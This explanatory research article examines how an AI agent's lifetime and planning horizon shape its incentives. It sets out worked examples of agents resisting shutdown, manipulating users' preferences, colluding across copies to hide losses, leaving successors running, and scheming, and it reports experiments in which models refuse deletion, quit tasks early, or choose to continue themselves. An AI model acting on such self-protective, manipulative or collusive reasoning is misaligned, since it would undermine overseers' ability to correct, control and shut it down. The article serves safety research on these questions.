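Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic about training, partly because GPT-4o, a language model, told him it would not infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence, because an answer in conversation doesn't show what an agent would do during a task.

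His objection makes the theorems a poor basis for predicting how many AI systems will resist shutdown. But an agent whose objective counts only the work it does itself still has an incentive to resist, because it loses something whenever it stops early. How much it loses depends on its remaining time.

### Influence over what people want

An AI system can also gain by changing the preferences of the people it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system that is rewarded at each step according to what the person wants then, and whose actions can change what the person will want later.

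In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first step earns a reward of −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later step earns 100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three, so the system's best policy is to show Bob the theories whenever its horizon is longer than two steps.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and one action permanently changes which set they have. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could ever earn without it, changing the person's preferences is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. The system may lose a lot of reward by making the change, but it does so only once. A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, since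 a system trained over five steps can't learn a method that takes ten.

A short horizon can also create an incentive, because the agent ignores any harm that comes after the horizon. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases a reader's engagement now but makes the reader lose trust in later recommendations. They say YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

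We can compare a short horizon with a known end using invented numbers. A trusting reader clicks on honest recommendations 2 times a day. Clickbait gets 5 clicks on the first day, but after that the reader clicks only once a day, whatever is recommended.

| System, over ten days | Behaviour | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only the present day | uses clickbait from the first day | 14 |
| Knows the end and counts all ten days | is honest for nine days, then uses clickbait | 23 |
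| Always honest | never uses clickbait | 20 |

The system that knows when the end will come uses clickbait on the last day and spends the reader's trust, as a supplier might do with its last order. A system that always plans as if two days remain never uses clickbait. Each day, it expects more clicks from saving the clickbait for tomorrow (2 + 5) than from using it today (5 + 1), so it keeps putting it off. The same endless delay ruined the agent with the growing reward, but here it protects the reader.

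A short horizon also does not remove the incentive to influence a person who judges the result only afterwards. In Bob's case, Carroll and colleagues show that a system whose reward depends on his final preferences does best by influencing him, even if it acts only once, because the influenced Bob is the one who judges. They conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that fully short-sighted systems may be less capable.

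### A timer that makes stopping the best choice

So far, the end of the agent's life has been a fact about its situation, but a designer can also give the agent an objective that rewards it for stopping. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) lists such a shutdown timer among the proposed solutions to the shutdown problem, the problem of training capable agents that will not resist when people switch them off.

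The timer uses rewards that depend on the time as well as on the state. The task lasts τ steps, and each step's reward lies between r_low and r_high. The largest possible difference between two totals for the task is therefore

D = τ · (r_high − r_low).

In the step after the task, the agent receives 0 if it has shut down and −C · D if it is still running, where C is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. Nothing after that step counts.

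The proof compares the best policy with one that certainly stops in time. Let p be the probability that the best policy stops in time. Even if it earns the highest possible reward for the task, its expected total is at most

τ · r_high − (1 − p) · C · D.

The policy that certainly stops never pays the penalty, so its total is at least τ · r_low, even if it does the task as badly as possible. The best policy can't have a lower total than this. It follows that (1 − p) · C · D is at most D, and therefore

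p ≥ 1 − 1/C.

For a task of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, D is 10. With C = 100, the penalty is 1,000 and an optimal agent stops in time with a probability of at least 99%. The true probability will usually be higher, because stopping in time rarely requires the agent to give up the whole value of the task. If guaranteeing that it stops in time reduces the best possible task reward by only 0.1, the probability that an optimal agent fails to stop in time is at most 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%.

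The proof requires a policy that is certain to stop, and real machines may not have one. If the most reliable policy fails to stop with probability δ, the same argument gives only p ≥ 1 − 1/C − δ, and raising C increases the expected loss from a failure to stop. With δ = 0.01% and C = 10,000, the penalty is 100,000 and the expected loss is 10, as much as the whole task is worth. An agent that could remove this risk by abandoning the task would be no worse off for doing so.

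An agent whose reward depends on whether someone presses a shutdown button could have a reason to prevent or cause the press. The timer avoids this problem because its deadline arrives whatever the agent does. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its clock, because a wrong clock could make it run past the deadline and incur the penalty. And since each reward is tied to a fixed time step, the agent is time-consistent, meaning that its preferences between plans don't change merely because time passes.

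However, the proof applies only to optimal agents. Training usually produces an approximate policy, which may pursue a different objective in situations unlike those it met in training. The agent also has to know the time, so its observations during training have to include the clock. Thornley and colleagues raise the practical objection that there may be no duration both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. The timer also doesn't settle what the agent might do if it can trade, has successors or doubts its clock.

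### Ten minutes of laundry

A timer gives the agent a reason to stop at the deadline, but not to let anyone stop it earlier. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and earns 1 unit for each minute of folding. If taking over the world requires at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But it could have a reason to spend two minutes making sure that nobody can switch it off before the ten minutes are up.

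If it does this, it folds for eight minutes. If it doesn't, and someone will switch it off at the start with probability q, it folds for an average of 10 · (1 − q) minutes. Protecting itself is better when

8 > 10 · (1 − q),

which means when q is above 20%. For a task of T minutes, the threshold is 2/T.

| Length of the task | Risk of early shutdown that makes two minutes of protection worthwhile |
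|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3.3% |
| 1 day | 0.14% |
| 1 year | 0.0004% |

An agent that lives forever and doesn't discount the future would have reason to protect itself against any risk, however small. But if an agent has a short task, spending two minutes on protection would use up a large part of its life, so a small risk isn't worth removing.

The 20% figure depends on when the shutdown would happen. If it is equally likely at any moment during the ten minutes, a robot that keeps folding loses only half its work on average when someone switches it off. A robot that protects itself might be switched off before it finishes doing so. Its expected total is 8 − 1.6q, compared with 10 − 5q for folding throughout, so protection is worthwhile only when q is above 59%.

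Spare time can lower the risk of shutdown at which an agent should protect itself. Suppose the robot earns its reward only if it finishes folding, which takes eight of its ten minutes. It has no other use for the remaining two minutes, so it should protect itself against even a tiny risk. If folding takes nine minutes, it doesn't have time for both, so it should never protect itself. A short life therefore most reliably reduces an agent's reason to resist shutdown when its work fills that life, early shutdowns are rare, and blocking them takes a long time.

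### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley and colleagues propose a different remedy that does not require a short life. They want to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start to its shutdown. Such an agent prefers folding ten shirts in ten minutes to folding five in the same time, but has no preference between any ten-minute trajectory and any twenty-minute one.

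Under a behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose an agent chooses at random between one coin in a short life and three coins in a long one, and also between two coins in a short life and three in a long one, but always chooses two coins in a short life over one. A single scale of value can't represent these choices, because the two random choices would require it to value all three options equally, while the agent prefers two coins to one. The agent therefore has no value function that compares lifetimes of different lengths, and no rate at which it would trade coins for a longer life.

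To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues run the agent through the same environment many times and reduce its reward for repeating a length. With two possible lengths, the reward for a coin of value c in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/2) · c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, m is the highest total it could collect at that length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long life in its first two runs, the formula multiplies its third-run reward by 0.9 for another long life and by 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't take turns between the two lengths. They prove that its best policy is to choose each length equally often and to collect as much as possible at whichever length it has chosen.

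They tested this on simple agents in small grids. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a square with a button that adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary rewards and ten with the new rewards, each for 131,072 runs.

| Measure | Ordinary rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pressing the delay button | close to 1 | close to 0.5 |
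| Neutrality between lengths (maximum 1) | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| Share of available coin value collected | 0.936 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button to extend their lives and took the coin worth 3. The other agents took that coin when they pressed the button and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

In a further test, the researchers made the rewards for the two lengths unequal by fixing one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores about 0.5, so a score at that level still allows a strong bias.

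Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that extends its life half the time could still be safe, because it would behave differently in the real world, where each action leads to several possible lifespans with different probabilities. Someone who is happy to decide by tossing a coin has no reason to give anything up to bias the coin. Likewise, an agent with no preference about how long it lives should refuse to give anything up for a higher chance of a longer life.

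This would change what the laundry robot should do. If it spends two minutes protecting itself from shutdown, it folds for eight minutes instead of ten in a full-length run, and for three instead of five if it stops after five minutes. Self-protection reduces its work at every run length, so the robot should refuse it however high the risk of early shutdown. An ordinary robot would protect itself if that risk were above 20%.

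This argument works only if the robot has to give something up to resist shutdown. If it has two minutes to spare and gives up nothing else by protecting itself, its lack of preference no longer gives it a reason not to. Thornley and colleagues also acknowledge that the step from choosing randomly in training to accepting shutdown in the real world is somewhat speculative. Their agents stored a separate choice for each situation in a table, and the experiments didn't test large neural networks or environments with uncertain lifetimes.

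Even if the proposal works, it addresses resistance to shutdown, not power-seeking in general. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible for any given lifetime could still gain from taking over a factory if it expects to run long enough to use it.

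## When a short-lived AI acts like a long-lived one

The laundry robot had ten minutes to work, and nothing after that affected its reward. The lifetime of a real AI system is harder to define because it depends on what we count as one agent. A chatbot finishes a reply in seconds, but the same model may be answering thousands of other people at that moment and may stay in use for a year. Even an agent that is short-lived by every definition may behave as if it had years ahead of it.

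### What counts as an AI system's lifetime

Suppose an AI system can stop work for ten minutes to build a tool that raises its output from 1 unit a minute to 1.25. It makes up the lost output 50 minutes after it stops work, so whether we predict that it will build the tool depends on which lifetime we use.

| What we count as the agent | Example of its lifetime | Does the tool pay back? |
|---|---|---|
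| One reply | 1 minute | no |
| One conversation | 30 minutes | no |
| One running copy | 1 day | yes |
| The model, while it is in use | 1 year | yes |

The last two answers assume that the tool stays available and that the system's objective counts the later work. Copies running side by side can make up the lost work much faster. If one copy builds the tool and 1,000 then use it, they make up the ten lost units in 2.4 seconds. A lifetime of 15 minutes per copy is then more than enough to build the tool and recover the lost work, although one copy working alone would need 50 minutes.

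A training episode is the period over which training adds up a system's rewards. If developers use ten-minute episodes, they don't reward the system for anything that happens after the ten minutes end, but they may later run it for a month. Episode length influences which objective the system acquires, but it doesn't set the system's lifetime.

*The Pando Problem* contrasts a single conversation with all the conversations that run on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems represent themselves, adds other candidates for what an AI might consider itself to be, including a persona, a line of successive models and the whole group of copies running at once. It argues that predictions about self-preservation depend on which of these a system identifies with. A system that identifies with its weights might resist their deletion, while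 one that identifies with a persona might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. A group of copies might sacrifice some of its members. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) connect the question of what counts as one AI to legal liability, since what looks like one agent is often a group of copies.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's description of itself changes its choices. They trained five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the running process, after removing anything that expressed a preference. They then presented each model with a proposal to shut down its current deployment, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. The table shows how often the models approved.

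| What the model learned to call "I" | Substitute is an identical copy | Substitute is an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with the process usually refused both, because it ends in both cases. Models that identified with their weights usually accepted the end of one copy if the same weights survived elsewhere. The scenarios were invented, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The results show which endings the models object to in words, but not whether they would act to prevent them.

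### Goals that outlast the agent

An agent that will stop in ten minutes can have a goal that covers the next 30 years. Suppose the laundry robot can either spend its ten minutes folding, which yields 10 units, or start a laundry business that will yield 1 unit a day for 30 years, for a total of about 10,950. It should fold if its objective counts only its own folding, but start the business if its objective also counts what the business produces after the robot stops.

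In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Carlsmith lists an adequate time horizon among the conditions. The system must care about consequences far enough ahead to gain the power and for the power to have an effect. A system with a short lifetime can meet this condition, because it can care about what happens after it stops. But something else, such as a company, a person or another program, then has to keep using the power for the system's goal. If the operator closes the robot's business that evening, the robot gains almost nothing by starting it.

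Developers deliberately give AI systems some long-term concerns. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith points out that a company may train a model to be harmless using short conversations, yet want it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for a decade. Refusing takes no time or power, so an AI can act on this concern without living long or seeking power. But an AI that aimed to minimise all future harm could serve that goal by gaining control over people who might cause harm. Training a model to refuse could accidentally give it this broader goal, since both lead to the same refusals.

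### Trade with someone who lives longer

An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes can still work for one that cares about the next ten years. Suppose a long-lived program offers the robot a better folding machine in return for two minutes of work that gives the program lasting access to the household's bank account. The machine doubles the robot's output, so the robot folds 16 units in its remaining eight minutes instead of 10 in ten. The robot would come out ahead as long as the work took less than five minutes.

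This can happen only if the robot meets a long-lived party that can provide its side of the trade before the robot stops, and if each expects the other to deliver. The robot has no reason to keep its promise once it has the machine, and the program can keep the machine if the robot does the favour first. A program that deals with many robots has a reputation to protect, but only if later robots can find out how it treated this one.

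*The Artificial Self* describes further obstacles. An AI system often can't check what the other party tells it, has no remedy if the other party cheats, and may face no penalty for breaking its own promises. If a chatbot refuses an offer and explains why, the user can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and make a better offer to a copy that doesn't remember the first one.

These obstacles make deals less likely, but a shorter life does not remove the incentive to trade. A shutdown timer does not remove it either, because the robot can do the favour and still stop on time. An operator can instead limit whom the agent deals with and inspect what it has done. The operator should also watch for short-lived agents whose lives overlap, because together they could keep a long arrangement going, like the team that replaced one member each year.

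### Cooperation between successive copies

A principal may use a new copy of the same agent for each task. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses whether these copies would help one another even if each cares only about its own episode. In its main example, each copy can press a button that gives it 1 unit and takes 10 from the next copy.

| | Previous copy refrained | Previous copy pressed |
|---|---|---|
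| This copy refrains | 0 | −10 |
| This copy presses | 1 | −9 |

Pressing earns this copy 1 unit more than refraining, whatever the previous copy did. But if every copy presses, each one after the first ends up with −9, instead of the 0 it would get if every copy refrained.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. This copy should therefore press, because it can't change what the previous copy did, and its episode will be over before the next copy could reward it for refraining.

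The argument for refraining is that the copies reason in almost the same way, so if this copy refrains, the previous one probably did too. Suppose the two make the same choice with probability s. If each choice is treated as evidence about what the previous copy did, refraining is worth −10 · (1 − s) and pressing is worth 1 − 10s. Refraining is therefore better when s is above 55%, which requires only a fairly weak similarity. A defender of causal decision theory would reply that refraining only gives this copy good news about the previous copy's choice, and that giving up a unit for good news is a mistake.

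The argument from similarity is weaker when a copy can see what the previous copy did. Suppose a firm starts a new copy of a trading agent each morning and rewards it only for that day's profit. A copy earns 10 units in a day and can spend 1 of them to set up a position that will earn the next copy 3. If every copy does this, each one after the first earns 12. But today's copy can look at the account, collect the 3 units and set up nothing, which earns it 13. Its own choice gives it no further evidence about what yesterday's copy did, because it already knows.

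A copy that followed updateless decision theory would still set up the position. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its own situation. A copy that didn't know which day it was, or what it would inherit, would prefer a policy that earns 12 a day to one that earns 10.

The firm might prefer that policy too, since it receives all the profits. It could prevent cooperation by using a differently designed agent each day, but it would lose about 2 units a day. The choice is harder if copies can also cooperate to hide losses from the firm.

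In *Open Problems with Myopia*, refraining represents deception, in which a system gives up reward now for a later benefit. The first copy gains nothing by refraining because it had no predecessor, but it may not know that it is the first. *The Artificial Self* gives several reasons to expect copies of an AI system to coordinate unusually well. A reader replied that this is mainly true of groups built for a shared task, such as swarms of coding agents.

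Training that reinforces individual actions should discourage this cooperation, because a copy that cooperates gets less reward in its own episode. But a developer who compares whole agents by their average results will favour those whose copies help one another.

### Training that selects for long-term behaviour

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this effect of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their simulated agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self, so its reward depends on both its present action and its previous one.

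| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the previous step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected in the previous step | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so training was meant to make the agent maximise only its present reward, which it would do by defecting.

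Simple learners, which adjusted their chance of defecting after each step, almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and −1/2 at every later step, while steady cooperators earn 0. Selection therefore tends to favour cooperators, even though it uses only the reward from a single step.

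Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate possible causes. In the first, cooperation appeared only when an outer learning process maximised total reward over more than one step. The second had no outer process and used Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward of each action. Because an agent usually repeats its previous action, its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from steps after it had cooperated, and its estimate for defecting from steps after it had defected. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting. The agent picked up a correlation between its past and present choices, much as the copies do in the argument from similarity, but it did not reason about copies.

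| Training method | Result | Result when learners change places |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learners | almost always defected | – |
| Selection among learners | often cooperated in large populations | mostly defected, with up to 20% cooperation in small populations |
| Outer process that counts several steps | often cooperated | mostly defected |
| Q-learning with a special start | mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs | never mostly cooperated |

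The Q-learning result is fragile. The agents cooperated only if Krueger and colleagues started them in the cooperative state and gave them one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, they always learned to defect.

The last column shows results for a remedy that Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. They moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This removed most of the advantage that selection had given cooperators.

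The remedy failed in a simulation of news recommendation. The system predicted which articles users would click on, but its recommendations also changed users' interests and which users stayed. Selection among 20 learners made predictions improve faster, but also made users' interests change faster and further. Having the learners change places did little to reduce this, perhaps because the groups of users grew apart and each needed different predictions. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can exploit such influence but not how large the effect would be on a real news site.

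*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* considers using the same prisoner's dilemma on language models. Krueger and colleagues designed the dilemma to test learning methods, so an experimenter would first need a way to tell a finished model what its goal is. A model might also cooperate because it imitates people in its training text who plan ahead. A reader suggested using an invented language to make simple imitation harder.

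Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that a model can reuse results from earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so training adjusts the earlier calculations to improve predictions across the whole sequence. This makes preparation within a text useful, but it doesn't give the model a goal that extends beyond the text.

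Training might also favour a long-term goal because it leads to better behaviour during training. Imagine a system that should sort all mail but has learned to prefer parcels. If it cares only about the present episode, it neglects letters and gets less reward. If it wants to sort parcels for years to come, it has a reason to sort everything now, so that training doesn't change its preference. The second version earns more reward, so training could move the system towards it. Training could instead remove the preference for parcels, and it's unclear from this argument which change is more likely.

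### Successors without a time limit

A short-lived agent can leave behind a program that runs for much longer. Suppose the laundry robot can spend one minute writing a helper program that doubles its output, so that it folds 18 units in the remaining nine minutes. Adding a rule that stops the helper at the deadline would take another minute and reduce the total to 16. If the robot's objective doesn't count anything after the deadline, the robot should leave the rule out, even though it gains nothing from the helper continuing to run.

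An agent can have stronger reasons to build a lasting successor. If its goal outlasts it, the successor can keep working toward that goal. A successor can also guarantee the agent's side of a trade. The robot that received a folding machine in advance had no reason to keep its promise, but if it could first set up a program that was certain to do the favour later, the other party could safely deliver the machine. A causal decision-maker may have the same reason to change how it makes decisions, if others will then offer it better terms.

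*Open Problems with Myopia* therefore proposes research on a "dumb decision theory". An agent that used it would defect against its own copies, never consider which copy it was and never build an agent that reasoned differently. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but not the last. In the button example, however, the causal agent has no reason to design later copies that refrain, because only those copies would benefit. It would have a reason if its goal included them, or if a partner would reward it before its own episode ended.

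Hao and Ho also asked their models how they would set up a more capable successor. The original models gave control to the operator in 96% of answers and made the successor their own continuation in 4%. Models trained to identify with their model family, goal or preferences chose continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. Those trained to identify with their running process or weights, which the successor could not preserve, did so in only 10% or 11%. Models were thus more likely to choose continuation when the "self" they identified with could pass to a successor, at least in a multiple-choice question.

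The operator can make the agent's objective count any program it leaves running. The robot would then add the stopping rule if leaving it out reduced its objective by more than 2 units. As with harm that continues after an agent stops, this works only if the operator can detect the program.

### Uncertainty about the clock

An agent that stops caring at a deadline may not know when the deadline has passed. If it has nothing better to do and loses nothing by continuing, even a tiny chance that its clock is fast is a reason to keep working. The shutdown timer reverses this incentive by penalizing the agent for running late. If the penalty is 1,000 and another step of work earns 1, the agent should stop once it thinks the chance that the deadline has passed is more than about 0.1%.

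The agent may also doubt that its shutdown will work. In the earlier timer example, with a penalty of 100,000, even a 0.01% chance of failure meant an expected loss of 10 units. A robot that earns 1 unit a minute should spend up to ten minutes building a guard program to remove that risk. With a penalty of 1,000, it should spend no more than six seconds. A very large penalty can therefore give an agent a reason to keep some control over what happens after it stops. Even a small penalty can do so if the agent has finished its task and has time to spare.

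Being unsure how long it will run can make an agent act as if it will run for a long time. Suppose an agent will almost certainly stop in ten minutes, but has a 1% chance of running for a year. Its expected remaining time is about 3.7 days. If it spends the ten minutes building the tool that raises its output to 1.25 units a minute, it will probably lose 10 units of output, but it has a 1% chance of gaining about 131,000. It should build the tool, even if the chance of running for a year were only 1 in 13,000.

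An agent may also not know which episode it is in. In another example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button earns 1 unit now but takes 10 from every copy after episode 1,000. A copy that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of those later copies should refrain for its own sake. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may act on the possibility with the higher stakes. A reliable clock and a deadline that the agent can check would reduce these doubts. But some doubt may be reasonable, because developers can pause, copy and reset AI systems without the systems knowing.

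### Are short-term goals natural or useful?

Some researchers doubt that training would produce a capable agent with only short-term goals. Such an agent has to understand distant consequences to plan well, and they expect most systems that reason about the distant future to care about it too. A goal without a deadline may also be simpler to learn than the same goal with one. Others reply that skill and goals are largely independent. An agent could predict next year's events very well and still prefer one unit of reward today to a thousand tomorrow. Engineers already build many programs that optimise only over a short period, but most of them lack the general planning ability that worries the sceptics.

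Carlsmith argues that an AI with only short-term goals could do much of the research on AI safety. It could write papers under supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs or test security.

Carlsmith also argues that short-term agents can help people reach long-term goals. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI system for the next step, reward it for a good suggestion, carry out the step and ask again. The system optimises only for the immediate reward. If the person can recognise a good step, the system's best policy is to suggest steps that lead towards the billion dollars. Carlsmith suggests thinking of the system as a series of separate agents, each with a very short horizon.

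This works only if the system can't take control of its own reward and the person can judge its suggestions. If the system can mislead the person, it has an incentive to offer plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith considers this less dangerous than a system with its own long-term goal, because the plans still aim to win the person's approval rather than to take power. But a plan can be harmful even if the system cares about nothing beyond the next minute. Someone who can't tell a legal plan from an illegal one could commit crimes for years on the system's advice.

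Carlsmith accepts several other objections. Some safety work may be too hard for people to check, and developers may not be able to control which goals training produces. Someone could turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, and competitors might get better results by training long-term agents directly. He sees no strong commercial case for agents with unlimited horizons, but a customer may want an agent to help a company grow over five years or manage a retirement fund. He therefore thinks developers may well train agents with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't need them.

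## What tests of language-model agents show

If language-model agents follow the theory, those near a known end should use up resources that will soon be useless and stop making investments they won't recover. Few experiments test this directly. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks, and most tests of agents with a deadline or a budget measure performance. Performance depends on skill as well as on how agents respond to the limit.

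### A simulated company with 50 days to run

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the cash it holds at the end, so customers, reputation and product quality have no terminal value. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large customers. Costs come immediately, but the benefits may take weeks. The run ends in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero.

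Sixteen models each played three times. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than $1 million. Their best runs ended with $12.6 million, $11.3 million and $2.4 million, but each model also went bankrupt at least once. A simple set of fixed rules, the best of 24 the researchers tried, earned $15.8 million without using a language model.

The best run by Claude Fable 5 shows why remaining time should matter in this game. The agent spent heavily enough on growth that the company's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30, and the profit came much later. On day 469, the agent wrote a cash forecast in which weekly operations spending fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the final five weeks. An agent should plan a cut like this if satisfied customers will soon be worth nothing to it. But the forecast also assumed that customers would leave, which would reduce the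 need for support anyway.

Chen and colleagues then cut the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. No evaluated model finished with more cash than it started with. The researchers conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even towards a short-term goal, so the length of the full game can't be the only reason for the poor results.

However, a skilled manager might also lose money in the first 50 days of a company that starts with no customers. The researchers tested their fixed rules only over 500 days, so there is no standard for judging play in the short game, and an agent that lost a little money might have played well.

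The short game can't show whether the models prefer early or late rewards, because the instructions set the goal and the shorter period changed what the agents could achieve as well as what they knew. It would be better to compare how much each agent spent on research and advertising in the first weeks of both versions. An agent that spent as much on these slow projects with 50 days left as with 500 would be ignoring the time limit.

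It is also unclear whose lifetime the 500 days represent. At the start of each simulated week, the software cleared the record of the agent's actions and kept only its instructions and a file of notes. The manager was in effect a series of about 70 short-lived agents, each passing its notes to the next, and some of them still planned for the last of the 500 days.

### Hurrying near the end of the context window

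A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. An agent's record of its own work gradually fills this window, and some models start wrapping up a task long before it is full. Developers call this "context anxiety".

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), an early account by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to believe its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt helped prevent the shortcuts and incomplete work.

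Cognition also found a simpler remedy. It enabled a one-million-token context window but capped the agent's use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. This comes close to isolating the effect of the model's estimate of its remaining context, because the change seems to have altered that estimate more than the context it could actually use. However, Cognition published no measurements of the effect, and the larger window may have changed other things too.

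An agent with time to spare before a deadline has no reason to spend extra resources on speed, so hurrying is a mistake. But if the agent underestimates its remaining time, hurrying may be a reasonable response to that estimate. A good experiment should therefore measure the agent's estimate of its remaining time as well as its behavior.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* confirms that Sonnet 4.5 finished work early as it neared its context limit, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Another Anthropic engineering post explains that summarising the earlier record wasn't enough to fix the problem in Sonnet 4.5, so engineers cleared the context window and gave a fresh agent a handover note, which they no longer needed to do with Opus 4.5. These are a developer's observations of its own models, but they suggest that only some models hurry and that different training can remove the behaviour.

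*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Six models attempted 270 puzzles each, all of which fitted well within the models' token limits. Other models checked the written reasoning for statements that the task was too long to finish.

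When a model expressed this worry, its accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than when it didn't, on puzzles with the same number of disks. Its correct solutions were also 54% longer. Giving up for lack of room accounted for 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 but only 5% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. These comparisons don't prove that worry caused the failures, because an attempt that is already going badly could lead to both the worry and the failure. The researchers also didn't vary the amount of room.

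Igbinedion and colleagues found somewhat better evidence by training a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such worry. The model solved 23 of 30 five-disk puzzles before training and 25 after, although the training included no five-disk puzzles. A version trained on all the correct solutions, including those that contained the worry, solved only 14. The difference suggests that models can learn to give up too early, although 30 puzzles is a small test.

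An agent may be able to keep working after its context window fills. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let four models replace parts of their record with a summary. This makes room for more steps but loses some detail, much as an agent might give up resources to gain time. The researchers set limits of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and warned each model when it was close to the limit.

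At a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer after the first warning, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised the record and continued. Opus 5.5 may not have been repeating Sonnet 4.5's mistake, because this limit was real and close. Still, at small limits it scored lower when it managed the record itself than when the software summarised it automatically. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better when it managed the record itself. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of document-research questions correctly, compared with 21% under automatic summaries.

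Some models also freed space they didn't need. The original instructions advised them to consider a summary only after using 85% of the limit. Without this advice and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary after using 29% of the space, and Opus 5.5 after using 16%. At limits of 128,000 or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then scored about 8 points below the automatic method. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi's training penalised overly long runs, which may have taught it to save tokens regardless of its limit. Early summaries therefore don't show that a model expects to stop soon.

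### Agents that can see their remaining budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web for answers. Each agent had one allowance for searches and another for page visits, and the run ended if the agent used up either. These allowances therefore work like a lifetime measured in actions. After every action, some agents saw how many searches and page visits they had used and how many they had left.

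The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Counter | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

An agent with 10 calls and the counter did about as well as one with 100 calls and no counter, and it cost a third less. Without the counter, raising the allowance from 30 calls to 100 added less than half a search per question. According to Liu and colleagues, these agents often stopped because they judged that they had an answer or were stuck, and they had no information about how many calls remained.

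Across three models and three sets of questions, agents with the counter were 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate than those without it. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The agents with the counter also received advice on how to search at different budget levels and a repeated reminder to make the best use of their resources. The advice alone might have helped, and testing agents with the same advice but no numbers would show how much the numbers add.

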